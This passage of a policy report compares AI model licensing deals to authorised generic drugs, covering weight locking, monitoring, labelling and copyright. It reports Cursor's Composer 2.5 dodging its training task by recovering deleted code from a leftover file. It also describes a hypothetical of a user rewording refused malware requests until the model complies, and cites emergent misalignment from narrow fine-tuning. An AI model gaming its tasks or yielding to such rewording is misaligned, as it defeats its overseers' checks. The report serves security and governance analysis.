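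Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said, "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers" (Welch, 2026, *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*).

These differences would matter if Gemini had a fault. Suppose Google discovered that it often confuses two heart drugs. Cloud Pro might have the same fault because of its origins. The smaller models might have learned it from Gemini's answers, or Apple's later training might have removed it. Correcting Gemini would not correct Apple's models, so Google would have to warn Apple, and Apple would have to test all five. Apple could replace a model on a server quickly, but a faulty model on a phone might remain until the owner installed an update.

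### Whose name the customer sees

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models under OpenAI's name through the Azure OpenAI service and under its own brand in Copilot. An office worker who asks Copilot to summarise a meeting may never think about OpenAI.

Apple shows customers only its own names, Siri AI and Apple Intelligence. Its June press release credits Google and Gemini in a single sentence near the end, but few iPhone owners will read it. News reports have done more to keep people aware of the connection. Late in 2026, The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI* still described the assistant as based on Google's Gemini models.

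Apple tells users when certain features send their data to Google's cloud. 9to5Mac's *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (2026) describes a message that asks for permission when someone generates a shape in Apple's office apps or uses similar features in its Freeform drawing app. Cult of Mac reports that the message also appears for image generation in apps such as Pages.

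The message is about privacy and does not identify who helped to train the model. If a phone answers a question without contacting a server, no data goes to Google and no permission is needed, even though the model on the phone was trained using Gemini. US drug labels have a similar gap, since they need not name the maker.

If Siri AI gives bad advice, most customers will blame Apple. Google's reputation would suffer mainly if journalists or Apple traced the fault to Gemini, which is possible because the deal is public.

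### Who pays whom

A drug distributor pays the brand company, but payments between Microsoft and OpenAI now go mostly from OpenAI, the developer, to Microsoft. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue under the April 2026 amendment, while OpenAI must keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap. Quartz (2026) cites a CNBC report that the rate is 20%.

If the 20% figure is right and applies to all of OpenAI's sales, OpenAI owes Microsoft $20 for every $100 of sales until its payments reach the cap. Microsoft owes OpenAI nothing when it sells an OpenAI model on Azure, though it has to pay for the computers. Microsoft has in effect paid for the licence in advance by investing in OpenAI and building much of OpenAI's computing capacity.

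Without a royalty, OpenAI has less reason to check how much Azure's customers use its models. But Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI, whereas Prasco has no comparable stake in Pfizer. This gives Microsoft an unusual reason to protect OpenAI's reputation, since its stake could lose value if it let customers misuse an OpenAI model and caused a scandal.

Apple and Google have not disclosed their terms. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) reports that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* cites a Financial Times report that the deal is a cloud contract rather than a licence.

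The reported price is low for the scale of the service. Rijo puts Siri's traffic at 2.5 billion requests a day, or more than 900 billion a year, so $1 billion would come to about a tenth of a cent per request. This figure is rough because some requests may never reach a Gemini-based model and Apple also has its own server costs. Like a drug distributor, Apple can set its own prices. It limits daily use of some features, such as image generation, and gives most subscribers to its iCloud+ storage plans a larger allowance.

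### Who answers for harm

The companies have not published the contract terms that divide legal responsibility between them, so an injured customer would have to start with the company that sold the product. Under its 2023 Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft defends business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over the output of Copilot or Azure's OpenAI models, provided they have kept the required safeguards in place. The commitment does not compensate someone who has followed dangerous advice.

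Plaintiffs can also sue both companies, as The New York Times did in December 2023 when it accused OpenAI and Microsoft of infringing its copyright. Unlike the women in the Depo-Provera cases, who released the distributors, someone harmed by an OpenAI model on Azure would have good reasons to keep Microsoft, the licensee, in the case. Microsoft is much richer than OpenAI, it chose the filters, and it may hold records of the conversation that OpenAI has never seen.

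The cause of a false answer would be harder to establish with Siri AI, because Apple supplies much of what goes into its answers. For current events and general knowledge, the assistant draws on Apple's information service, and Apple pays news publishers to use their reporting. A false answer might come from a bad source that Apple chose, from Apple's training, or from something the model learned from Gemini. Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers keep no copy of the request, so an expert might have only the user's record. Apple has promised to publish the software that runs on those servers, which could at least help establish which version was in use.

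Apple also writes the warnings for users. A footnote to its June announcement tells them not to rely on the vision accessibility features VoiceOver and Magnifier for navigation, in high-risk situations, or to diagnose or treat a medical condition. If courts followed the reasoning of the drug cases, Apple would usually be the first company held responsible for harm from Siri AI, and Google would be responsible mainly for faults in Gemini that it knew about and failed to report to Apple.

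### Claude on Amazon Bedrock

Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, sells access to models from several developers, including Anthropic's Claude. According to Amazon's user guide as of 2025, Amazon copies each developer's model software into accounts that its own staff run. The developer has no access to those accounts, so Anthropic cannot see customers' prompts, Claude's answers or Bedrock's logs. Amazon runs automated checks for abuse.

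New customers must tell Anthropic how they intend to use Claude before they start, but Anthropic cannot compare that description with what they later do. A company that said it wanted to summarise contracts could start using Claude to write fraudulent emails, and only Amazon could notice.

Amazon's Bedrock is a simpler arrangement than Microsoft's with OpenAI or Apple's with Google. Amazon sells Claude under the Claude name and adds little to it, much as a wholesaler sells a branded drug. Even so, Anthropic sets rules for using Claude and depends on Amazon to detect most violations.

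### How close these deals come to an authorised generic

| | Authorised generic | OpenAI's models at Microsoft | Google's technology at Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can make or run it** | Usually only the brand company | Microsoft, on its own machines | Apple, partly on Google's machines |
| **Who monitors use** | Nobody, for most drugs | Microsoft | Apple filters requests but cannot review them later |
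| **Who may alter it** | Nobody, beyond appearance and packaging | Microsoft and its customers | Apple, extensively |
| **Name on the product** | Distributor's or a generic name | OpenAI's on Azure, Microsoft's on Copilot | Apple's |
| **Who pays** | Distributor pays the brand company | OpenAI pays Microsoft a capped share of revenue | Apple reportedly pays Google a yearly sum |
| **Who answers for harm** | Mainly the approval holder | Depends on private terms and the facts | Probably Apple first |

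None of these cases matches an authorised generic exactly. Microsoft sells OpenAI's standard models on Azure, but under OpenAI's name. Copilot and Siri AI omit the developer's name, but Microsoft combines the model in Copilot with its own software and instructions, and Apple has changed the models in Siri AI so much that Federighi could deny using any that Google sells.

Microsoft's Copilot is probably the closest match to an authorised generic, because it can run the same model that OpenAI sells. Apple is more like a company that hires the brand's chemists to help it develop a new medicine, and that would need its own FDA approval. Apple's separate safety layer also fits this comparison, since an approval holder has to monitor its own product.

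The main thing missing from the AI deals is a public duty to report problems, like the drug distributor's duty to report side effects. Microsoft could report problems to OpenAI without breaking its privacy promise. For example, it could describe in general terms a new way customers had found around a model's refusal to help with malware, without sharing their conversations. The companies may already do this in private, but customers and regulators cannot check.

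The cases show that developers will license weights to a few very large partners, but they don't show that smaller licensees would be equally safe. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI and has spent years running secure data centres. Apple built a system to verify software on a competitor's machines. A regional software company would probably have neither a financial stake in the developer nor the engineers to do similar work. The developer might therefore insist on technical locks of the kind Google uses when it installs Gemini on a customer's own hardware.

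In all three arrangements, the company that runs the model sets most of the day-to-day controls on its use. The developer still has influence through how it trains the weights, which models it licenses, and any conditions in the contract. This division could help safety, since a developer under pressure to grow may supervise its own customers laxly, and Microsoft or Apple may be stricter because it has more to lose. But a developer that cannot see how people use its model will be slower to discover faults that appear only in use.

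The developer's position is weakest when it disagrees with its licensee. If OpenAI thought Microsoft's filters were too loose, it could complain or sue, but it would be confronting a major shareholder that is also its main cloud provider. Google has more leverage over Cloud Pro because it owns the machines, but even if Google switched them off, Apple's other four models would keep running.

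## Weights locked on a customer's own machines: Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud

Google Distributed Cloud lets customers run Gemini on their own machines without being able to read its weights. This reverses the arrangement in Google's deal with Apple, where Google owns some of the machines but cannot read what runs on them. Shirodkar (2025), a Google vice president, announced in April 2025 that customers would be able to run Gemini in their own data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their latest models this way at the time, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*.

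If the lock on the weights works, a licensee can use the model but cannot copy it, much as a drug distributor can sell tablets but cannot make more of them.

### What Google offers

Google Distributed Cloud, which puts Google's cloud software on a customer's premises, comes in a connected version, which needs an internet link to Google, and an air-gapped version, which has no link to Google or the internet. The air-gapped version suits defence ministries, intelligence agencies and others that cannot risk a connection. Google supplies the hardware for air-gapped sites, while connected customers can use their own (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*).

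Gemini became generally available on air-gapped sites in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and the connected version entered public preview a few days later. According to *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026), by the end of October 2026 air-gapped customers could run Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Google recommends for quick responses.

In the connected version, the customer owns the server but has little control over it. Google Cloud specifies a Dell server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic. The customer buys the server, gives Google the server's identification numbers, and waits for a Google technician to install the software. After that, the customer maintains the hardware and Google manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*.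 Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) warned that, in the preview, customers had to ask their Google representative to disable a project.

Other companies can resell the product. Cirrascale, a small cloud company, offers Gemini on similar servers in its own data centres or on a customer's premises, with or without a connection. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that customers could pay per user, per token or at a flat rate for each machine (*Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server*, 2026). Cirrascale resembles a distributor of authorised generics, except that it sells the model under the Gemini name.

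### Thirteen minutes to copy a model

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has weights that fill about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A network link that carries 10 billion bits a second can copy them in a little over 13 minutes. A drug company can't copy its product this way, because it has to manufacture every dose.

A developer can slow the copying of weights by limiting how fast data can leave the machine. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes limited input and output channels among the elements of a secure system. If the machine could send out only 10 million bits a second, copying the weights out would take more than nine days, while sending an answer of 1,000 words would take about 0.005 seconds. The customer runs its own network, so the limit would have to be inside the machine. The limit would not stop someone from removing the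 disks, so the developer also has to encrypt the weights.

### How the lock works

The developer encrypts the weights before they leave its control, so the licensee can keep the file on an ordinary disk but can't use it without the key. To produce an answer, the licensee's machine has to decrypt the weights without letting the licensee see them. Methods of computing on encrypted data would avoid this step, but they are not yet practical for AI models, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

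It does this in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an area of a computer that the rest of the computer cannot read. An administrator can normally inspect anything in a machine's memory, but in an enclave the hardware blocks this, even for the operating system, and turns off the debugging tools programmers use to watch software run. Engineers call this confidential computing. Google's connected version runs Gemini in confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves large enough to hold a whole operating system.

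The enclave has to include the GPUs, which are separate chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how recent Nvidia hardware does this. The GPUs start in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts their links to the main processor and to each other. Many phones and laptops have no GPU with such a mode. For these devices, *Amulet* (2025) proposes that the enclave scramble the weights first, so that an unprotected GPU can do the arithmetic without receiving the originals.

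The developer also needs to know which software is running in the enclave, because a dishonest licensee could load a program that writes the decrypted weights to a disk. The developer can check this through remote attestation. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software as it loads and signs the hash with a secret key. Because the signature can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, the developer can verify it from a distance without relying on the licensee's word.

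Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how the developer then releases the key to the weights. The enclave creates a temporary public and private key pair and includes the public key in its signed attestation. The developer's key server checks the signature and compares the software's hash with a list of approved versions. If both checks pass, the server uses the public key to encrypt the key to the weights and sends it back. Only the enclave has the private key, so a licensee that intercepts the message can't decrypt it.

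The key server could also check which machine is requesting the key. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licences that tie weights to one device, so a file copied to another machine would not open. Google already has the identification numbers of each connected customer's server, which would make this check easier.

The licensee needs protection too, because the software in the enclave reads the licensee's prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to examine the source code. Each party can then compile the code and compare the result with the version in use. If the two are identical, nobody has secretly added a function that copies the prompts or the weights.

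### A 30-day lease

Closing a licensee's account on the key server does not stop a model that is already running, because the enclave has already decrypted the weights. For a licence to expire on time, the approved software must itself erase the key and the weights when the period ends, using a clock that the licensee cannot turn back.

Suppose a hospital has a 30-day lease on a model that helps doctors check prescriptions. The enclave receives its key on day 0 and sends a new attestation on day 25. The developer's server confirms that the hospital is still running an approved version and extends the lease to day 55, without any interruption that the doctors would notice.

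On day 31 the developer discovers that this version confuses two heart drugs. It removes the version from the approved list and offers a corrected one. A careful hospital would install the correction that afternoon, but one that ignored the offer could keep using the faulty version for another 24 days, until day 55. By then the server would have refused to renew the lease, and the software would erase the weights.

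Google's connected version gives the customer much less time without a connection. The customer's machine and Google exchange a regular signal, which Google calls a heartbeat. If the signal stops for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the confidential virtual machines shut down until it returns. This works like a half-hour lease that renews continually. Google can use it to stop a machine quickly, but a broken internet cable can also stop the machine. The hospital would hardly notice a two-hour network failure under a 30-day lease, but under Google's rule it would lose the model for about an hour and a half.

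A developer could also refuse to renew the keys because of an unpaid bill or a political disagreement. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that some customers will not accept that risk. The contract could limit the grounds for refusal, allow a grace period, and appoint an independent trustee to renew the keys if the developer went bankrupt.

An offline hospital cannot contact the key server on day 25, but it could save the enclave's request on a portable drive, take the drive to a connected computer, and bring back the encrypted key. Air-gapped customers already receive software in much the same way. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells them to download it elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive, and verify that the files have not changed. If nobody made the trip, the hospital's model would stop on day 30.

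A power cut would also be a problem, because it would erase the key from the enclave's memory. An on-site key server would solve this, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever controls the server may be able to decrypt the weights if only software rules prevent it. The server would therefore need its own enclave, which they say is hard to build on some current systems.

Driggers described a simpler arrangement for Cirrascale's machines, which hold Gemini only in volatile memory: "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone." To load a new version, the machine connects briefly to Google over a private line. If a customer can never allow a connection, Cirrascale wipes the server and replaces it with one that holds the new version. An offline customer might need the same replacement after a long power cut, so keeping a spare machine running would be wise.

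According to 葉 (2026), in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, Google also plans to bring Gemini to Google Cloud Dedicated, a service that local companies operate for customers in Europe and elsewhere. This would give customers more independence, because the local operator can keep the system running for up to 12 months without any connection to Google and can block updates in extreme cases. Google has not given a launch date for Gemini on the service or explained how the 12-month period would apply to Gemini's weights. If it did apply to them, an operator could keep a faulty version in use for a year. A government worried that a foreign company might switch off its services may accept that risk.

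### When the licensee has the machine

The lock depends on hardware in the licensee's building, where a person with physical access can attempt attacks that are impossible over a network. Researchers have broken some of these hardware protections. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone with physical access might recover weights from a GPU's memory even when confidential computing is on. It proposes splitting and rearranging the weights in memory, so that an attacker who read them would struggle to reassemble them.

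Chip makers have generally not tried to protect enclaves from someone who holds the machine. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the designs are meant to resist hostile software. The trend has been towards enclaves that slow the computer very little but resist physical attacks less well. Makers offer them together with cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google, and anyone relying on an enclave has to judge separately whether its surroundings are safe. When a software update can fix a flaw, Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise operators to install it promptly. The developer can enforce this by refusing keys to machines without the update.

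A cloud company can guard its own data centre, but the guards at a licensee's site work for the licensee, so they don't protect the developer from their employer. Driggers said that Cirrascale's machine shuts down and records a marker if someone tampers with it, and that the machine must then go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. This would deter a curious technician, but a foreign intelligence service with a spare machine to practise on would be much harder to stop.

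The research institute RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, the top two are meant to protect dangerous models from attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the world's most capable states, and they require an enclave protected against physical attacks. If the survey is right about current enclaves, a locked server on a customer's premises probably would not meet either level. A developer could reasonably put a medium-sized model in a bank's server room and keep its most dangerous one in its own data centres.

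### Privacy against monitoring

An enclave can hide a customer's prompts from the developer as well as the developer's weights from the customer. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* presents both protections as one feature. A bank that cannot send its clients' files to Google can therefore still use Gemini, but the developer loses the information it would normally use to detect misuse.

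Sambi says that Google's software can log every request to a model, which helps customers that must show auditors how they use AI. On an air-gapped site, these logs stay behind the customer's security barrier, and Google receives no record of use unless the customer chooses to send one. The connected version sends some operating figures to Google's monitoring service, so Google may be able to see how busy a machine is, but this would reveal little about what people are asking.

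Suppose an employee of an offline government agency wants the model to write software that would disable a foreign hospital's computers. The model refuses, and the employee rewords the request 500 times until the model complies. On a hosted service, hundreds of similar refused requests from one account would probably attract attention, and the developer could suspend the account and fix the weakness. At the offline site, only the agency can see the attempts, so if the agency ordered the work, nobody who objects will learn of it.

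The enclave itself could provide some monitoring. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, considers using enclaves to monitor AI without exposing private data. It notes that proving purely mathematically which model produced an answer would slow the model by several orders of magnitude, whereas confidential virtual machines can run ordinary software. A developer could place a classifier in the enclave to read each prompt and answer, and let only a summary out. The summary might list 40 refused requests about malware in March, without quoting any of them. The customer could inspect the classifier's code to confirm that nothing else leaves.

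An offline site could deliver this summary with its monthly request for a key, and the developer could refuse to renew the lease without it. This would be a good compromise for a hospital or bank. An intelligence agency might object even to disclosing the number of requests about a subject, since a sudden increase could reveal an operation. The summary also would not show whether the 40 requests came from a criminal or from a security team testing its own network, so the developer would need the customer's help to find out.

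Developers may also lose some of their ability to monitor hosted models. *Confidential Inference Systems* describes designs in which a customer's prompts are readable only inside the enclave, and Anthropic says it is developing such technology so that users do not have to rely on trust alone. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post, estimates a chance of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027. If they do, a developer may know little more about its own customers' conversations than about those on a licensee's machine, although it will still be able to correct the hosted model immediately.

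### Which controls survive the transfer

The developer's strongest remaining control is over which software version runs. Any change to the approved software changes its hash, and the key server will not release the key. The licensee therefore cannot retrain the model or remove its safeguards, as it could with an ordinary copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that the developer must withdraw approval from old versions with security flaws, because an attacker could otherwise run one of them to reach the weights.

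The developer can also still make the weights expire, as long as the hardware's protection is not broken and the software has a reliable clock. Expiry works like the shelf life of a drug company's tablets, since a forgotten copy on a backup drive becomes useless when nobody renews its key. The drawback is that the customer depends on the developer's continued consent.

Filters remain effective if they run inside the enclave as part of the approved software. A filter elsewhere on the machine is much weaker, because the customer can route prompts around it. SiliconANGLE reported that Google's release included tools to detect harmful content and enforce policies. If the customer's administrators can adjust these tools, the tools will enforce the customer's policy, which may differ from Google's. A developer could set a minimum standard in the approved software and let customers make it stricter.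 Even then, the filters would become outdated at an offline site, and anyone who found a way around them could keep using it until the next update.

Monitoring is weaker on a connected machine and largely disappears on an offline one, which also makes distillation harder to prevent. The lock hides the weights but not the answers, so a licensee could train a competing model on millions of collected answers. A host might notice the unusual volume of requests, but the developer of an offline model would need to cap the number of answers under each lease, and the enclave could count them.

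Faults take longer to fix where the customer can postpone an update. The developer can fix a hosted model for everyone within hours. It can force a connected licensee to update by refusing to renew a short lease, but an offline licensee may keep the fault until somebody brings a drive or a new server. The licence should require offline sites to have a way to receive urgent warnings, even if only by telephone, so that staff can stop using the faulty feature.

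The developer cannot recall a leaked copy of the decrypted weights. Anyone who has the copy can run it on any suitable hardware without a key, so neither the lease nor the filters restrict its use. A stolen file that is still encrypted does less immediate harm, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief may store it for years in the hope of obtaining the key or breaking the encryption. They advise against protecting too many copies with the same key, because one stolen key would decrypt them all.

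## An unlabelled and altered model: Kimi K2.5 in Cursor

The lock on Gemini stops customers from retraining the model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2.5 model, so other companies can retrain it and sell the result under their own names. In March 2026 the American company Cursor did so without telling its customers.

### How an outsider identified the model

Cursor makes a program in which AI models write and edit software. It launched its Composer 2 model as "frontier-level coding intelligence" and did not mention Kimi, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Within hours, a developer known as Fynn routed Cursor's network traffic through a program that displayed each request, and found an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". The letters "rl" probably stand for reinforcement learning, in which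 a model attempts many tasks and is trained to repeat what scored well. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and soon did the same for Composer 2, so later customers could not repeat the check.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the link within hours. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said that leaving Kimi out of the announcement had been a mistake. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on 20 March. The statement said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor therefore had the developer's permission, as the distributor of an authorised generic does.

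It is less clear whether Cursor also had to display Kimi's name. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified MIT licence. The standard MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell software as long as they keep its copyright notice. Moonshot added a condition that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface, even if it runs an altered version. Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue was more than $1 billion, or over $83 million a month, so it was probably well above the limit. VentureBeat doubted that Cursor had initially complied. But the companies have not published the terms of the commercial partnership, which may have differed from those of the public licence.

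The same month, the Japanese retailer Rakuten released the weights of Rakuten AI 3.0, a large Japanese-language model, and users noticed that its configuration file listed the architecture of DeepSeek V3. Rakuten's announcement had not named DeepSeek. A shared architecture does not prove that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights, but Rakuten and DeepSeek had both published their weights, so anyone could compare them. Cursor's customers cannot make such a comparison because they have only hosted access to Composer 2.

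Cursor has since been more open. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and explains why Cursor chose it. Rush thanks the Kimi K2.5 team in *A technical report on Composer 2*. In May, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* named Kimi K2.5 as the base of the next version too.

### What a model's label should say

An authorised generic omits the brand name, but its label must still name the active ingredient. A woman who received Prasco's injection could see from the label that it contained medroxyprogesterone acetate, even if the packet did not mention Pfizer. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 did not name its base model, which is the closest equivalent to an active ingredient.

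Suppose researchers discover that a certain phrase makes Kimi K2.5 write code with a hidden security hole. A bank whose programmers use Composer 2 should test for the same fault, but it won't know to do so unless it knows that Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5. It also needs to know which version it is using, because Cursor can replace the model without changing the product's name. If the test finds the hole, the bank needs someone to report it to.

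A short label could cover all of this:

| Item | Closest equivalent for a drug | Possible entry for Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | Active ingredient | Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI |
| **Version** | Lot number | A unique number for these weights, with a release date |
| **Changes** | None, because the drug is the same | Further training by Cursor, mainly on code |
| **Tests** | Approved uses and known side effects | Results for the finished model, with the tester's name |
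| **Contact** | Address of the maker, packer or distributor | Cursor, which passes on faults in the base model to Moonshot |

Drug labels have no equivalent of the entry for changes. Once a pharmacist knows an authorised generic's active ingredient, strength and dosage form, there is little else that matters about it, but a buyer learns much less from knowing only that a product contains Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 are both built on that model and behave differently.

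Cursor could object that naming Kimi would make customers think they were buying Kimi under another name, but a label that also described the changes would address this. A better objection is that naming the base helps attackers, who can download Kimi K2.5, look for weaknesses on their own machines, and try them on Composer 2. But Fynn identified the base in only a few hours, so secrecy would probably not have delayed a determined attacker for long. If secrecy did matter for a particular product, the seller could give the details to its business customers in confidence.

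Labels would help the companies that build on open weights, as well as their customers. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a commercial agreement with one.

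If Alibaba found a serious fault in Qwen, it could publish a warning, but without a customer list it would not know to notify Airbnb. Airbnb would have no contractual duty to tell Alibaba about a fault it discovered. In the quinapril recall, Pfizer could rely on each wholesaler knowing whom it had supplied. Nobody keeps such records for weights that anyone can download, so Airbnb and DoorDash would have to keep their own inventories and watch for warnings. They would also need time to act on a warning, since DoorDash estimated that replacing a model embedded in one of its larger systems could take six months.

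The committees worried mainly about dependence on China. Under the heading "Know What Is Running", they recommended better information about which models American companies use. This information would be just as useful for American models, which can also have faults. But the committees' report may give companies a reason to hide a Chinese base model if they expect political trouble for disclosing it. Faisal (2026) reports in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models.

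### How further training changes a model

Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into Moonshot's Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. *Model Drop*, in the newsletter handyai, puts Cursor's share for Composer 2.5 at 85%.

These shares show that Cursor did far more than rename Kimi, but they do not measure how much of Kimi's behaviour remains. Most of a model's general knowledge may come from its original training even if a later stage used more computing. A very small amount of further training can also make very important changes, such as removing a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests.

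Cursor trained the model in two stages. It first continued the model's pretraining on a large body of text, mostly computer code. It then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks, in an environment that closely copied its own product. This second stage could adjust all of the model's roughly one trillion parameters. On CursorBench, a test Cursor built from its own engineers' work, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test, they scored 47.3 and 61.7.

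The gain was smaller on another public test, SWE-bench Multilingual. Kimi scored 65.1 when Cursor ran the test, and Composer 2 scored 73.7. However, Moonshot had reported 73.0 for Kimi with its own set-up. Results therefore depend partly on the software around the model, so a label should include who ran the tests and how.

Composer 2 would fail any sameness test like the one ordinary generics must pass, because Cursor retrained Kimi to make it behave differently. The retraining is good for customers who want better code, but Moonshot's test results are for the original Kimi, which Cursor's customers are not using.

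Some changes were unintended. During Composer 2's training, the model began leaving long passages of its reasoning in code comments, and at times used only one of its tools. Cursor added further rewards to correct this. While training Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs and had the model rebuild them. The model sometimes avoided the work, in one case by working out the format of a leftover file to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor says its monitoring tools found these problems. Moonshot could not have found them by testing Kimi, because they appeared during Cursor's training.

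Further training can affect safeguards too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The retrained model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a computer security class. Cursor had no reason to train on deliberately flawed code, so Composer 2 probably did not change in this way. But the experiment shows that training on one narrow task can alter a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, and a coding test would not reveal that change.

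The technical report describes tests of coding accuracy, ambiguous instructions, unwanted edits, code quality and interruptions, but lists no test of whether Composer 2 still refuses requests that Kimi would refuse, such as requests for help with malware. Cursor may have run such tests without publishing them. A company that looks only at coding scores has little reason to preserve refusals. In Cursor's comparison on Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's filters blocked five of the tasks given to GPT-5.4, and each blocked task counted as zero.

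A weight licence could deal with this by requiring the licensee to repeat the developer's safety tests after any further training and to publish both sets of results. If the original model refused 95 out of 100 requests for help with malware and the altered one refused 60, customers should be able to see the lower figure. The licensee should also add tests for its own use of the model. For example, a coding assistant that can run commands on a customer's computer needs tests of whether it deletes files without permission.

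The licence would have to define which changes require a new test. The European Commission's guidelines use computing power to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Their threshold is one-third of the computing power used to train the original model, which Cursor's training would easily exceed, but an experiment like Betley's would fall far below it. A safer licence would require a short set of tests after every change to the weights and a full set after a large one.

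### Whether weights can be copyrighted

Moonshot's display rule, or a rule about repeating tests, can be enforced only if the licence that contains it is valid. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that developers own any rights in their weights that they can license. If developers own no such rights, a company that downloads published weights may not need permission to use them.

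Copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to a client who instructs an artist, and does not treat the client as the picture's author. Henderson and Lemley apply the same reasoning to training, where a developer's staff choose the data and methods but an automated process sets the individual weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights mostly serve to make a model work.

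Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from compiled computer programs, which courts protect even though they are also long strings of numbers that few people can read. They argue that a compiled program is a translation of code that somebody wrote, whereas nobody writes weights in any form. A developer could also claim its training data as a creative compilation, but it rarely owns the data, and gathering whatever is available on the internet takes little creativity. The software that runs the weights probably qualifies for copyright, but a user can usually replace it with other software that does the same job.

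This argument seems persuasive, and it is especially damaging to open-weight licences. An open-source software licence works because the software is under copyright, so anyone who breaks the conditions loses the right to copy it. If Moonshot has no copyright in Kimi K2.5, it cannot threaten to withdraw that right from a company that leaves out the name.

### What contract law can add

Without copyright, the developer can still claim that the user agreed to a contract. Henderson and Lemley note that American courts usually enforce online terms if users had to click to accept them, as people who download Llama from Meta's official page must do. But others often upload copies elsewhere with the terms altered or missing, and somebody who downloads one of those copies has not agreed to the developer's terms.

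A developer may be unable to enforce even a valid contract, because federal copyright law pre-empts some state-law claims, including contract claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Federal courts disagree about which contract claims are pre-empted. Some follow a 1996 decision, *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, and generally enforce the contract. The federal appeals court in New York was less willing to do so in 2022, when it rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached Genius's terms by copying lyrics. Genius did not own the copyright in the lyrics, and a developer similarly might not own a copyright in its weights.

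The result would probably depend on the term. A promise to pay has a good chance of surviving. So does a ban on using a model for fraud or malware, because it protects the public and does more than restrict copying. A ban on building a competing model is the most vulnerable. It may also conflict with competition law, and judges may have little sympathy for developers that trained on other people's work without asking. A developer that borrowed its terms from the drug contracts in the FTC's study could therefore probably collect its royalty, but might not be able to stop the licensee from building a competing model.

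Developers have also been reluctant to sue. Henderson and Lemley found that some had suspended accounts, but none had gone to court for damages or an order to stop a prohibited use. They suggest that developers may fear winning, because a ruling that strengthened online terms could help websites sue developers for collecting training data. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to prohibit than leave that decision to private licences.

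### Meta's rule about the Llama name

Meta's licence for its Llama models requires much more credit than Moonshot's. Since Llama 3.1, a company of any size that distributes a product containing the model has had to display "Built with Llama" prominently on a website, in the interface or in the documentation. If the company uses Llama to train or improve another model and makes that model available, the new model's name must begin with "Llama". If Cursor had based Composer 2 on Llama, it would have had to call the model something like "Llama Composer 2".

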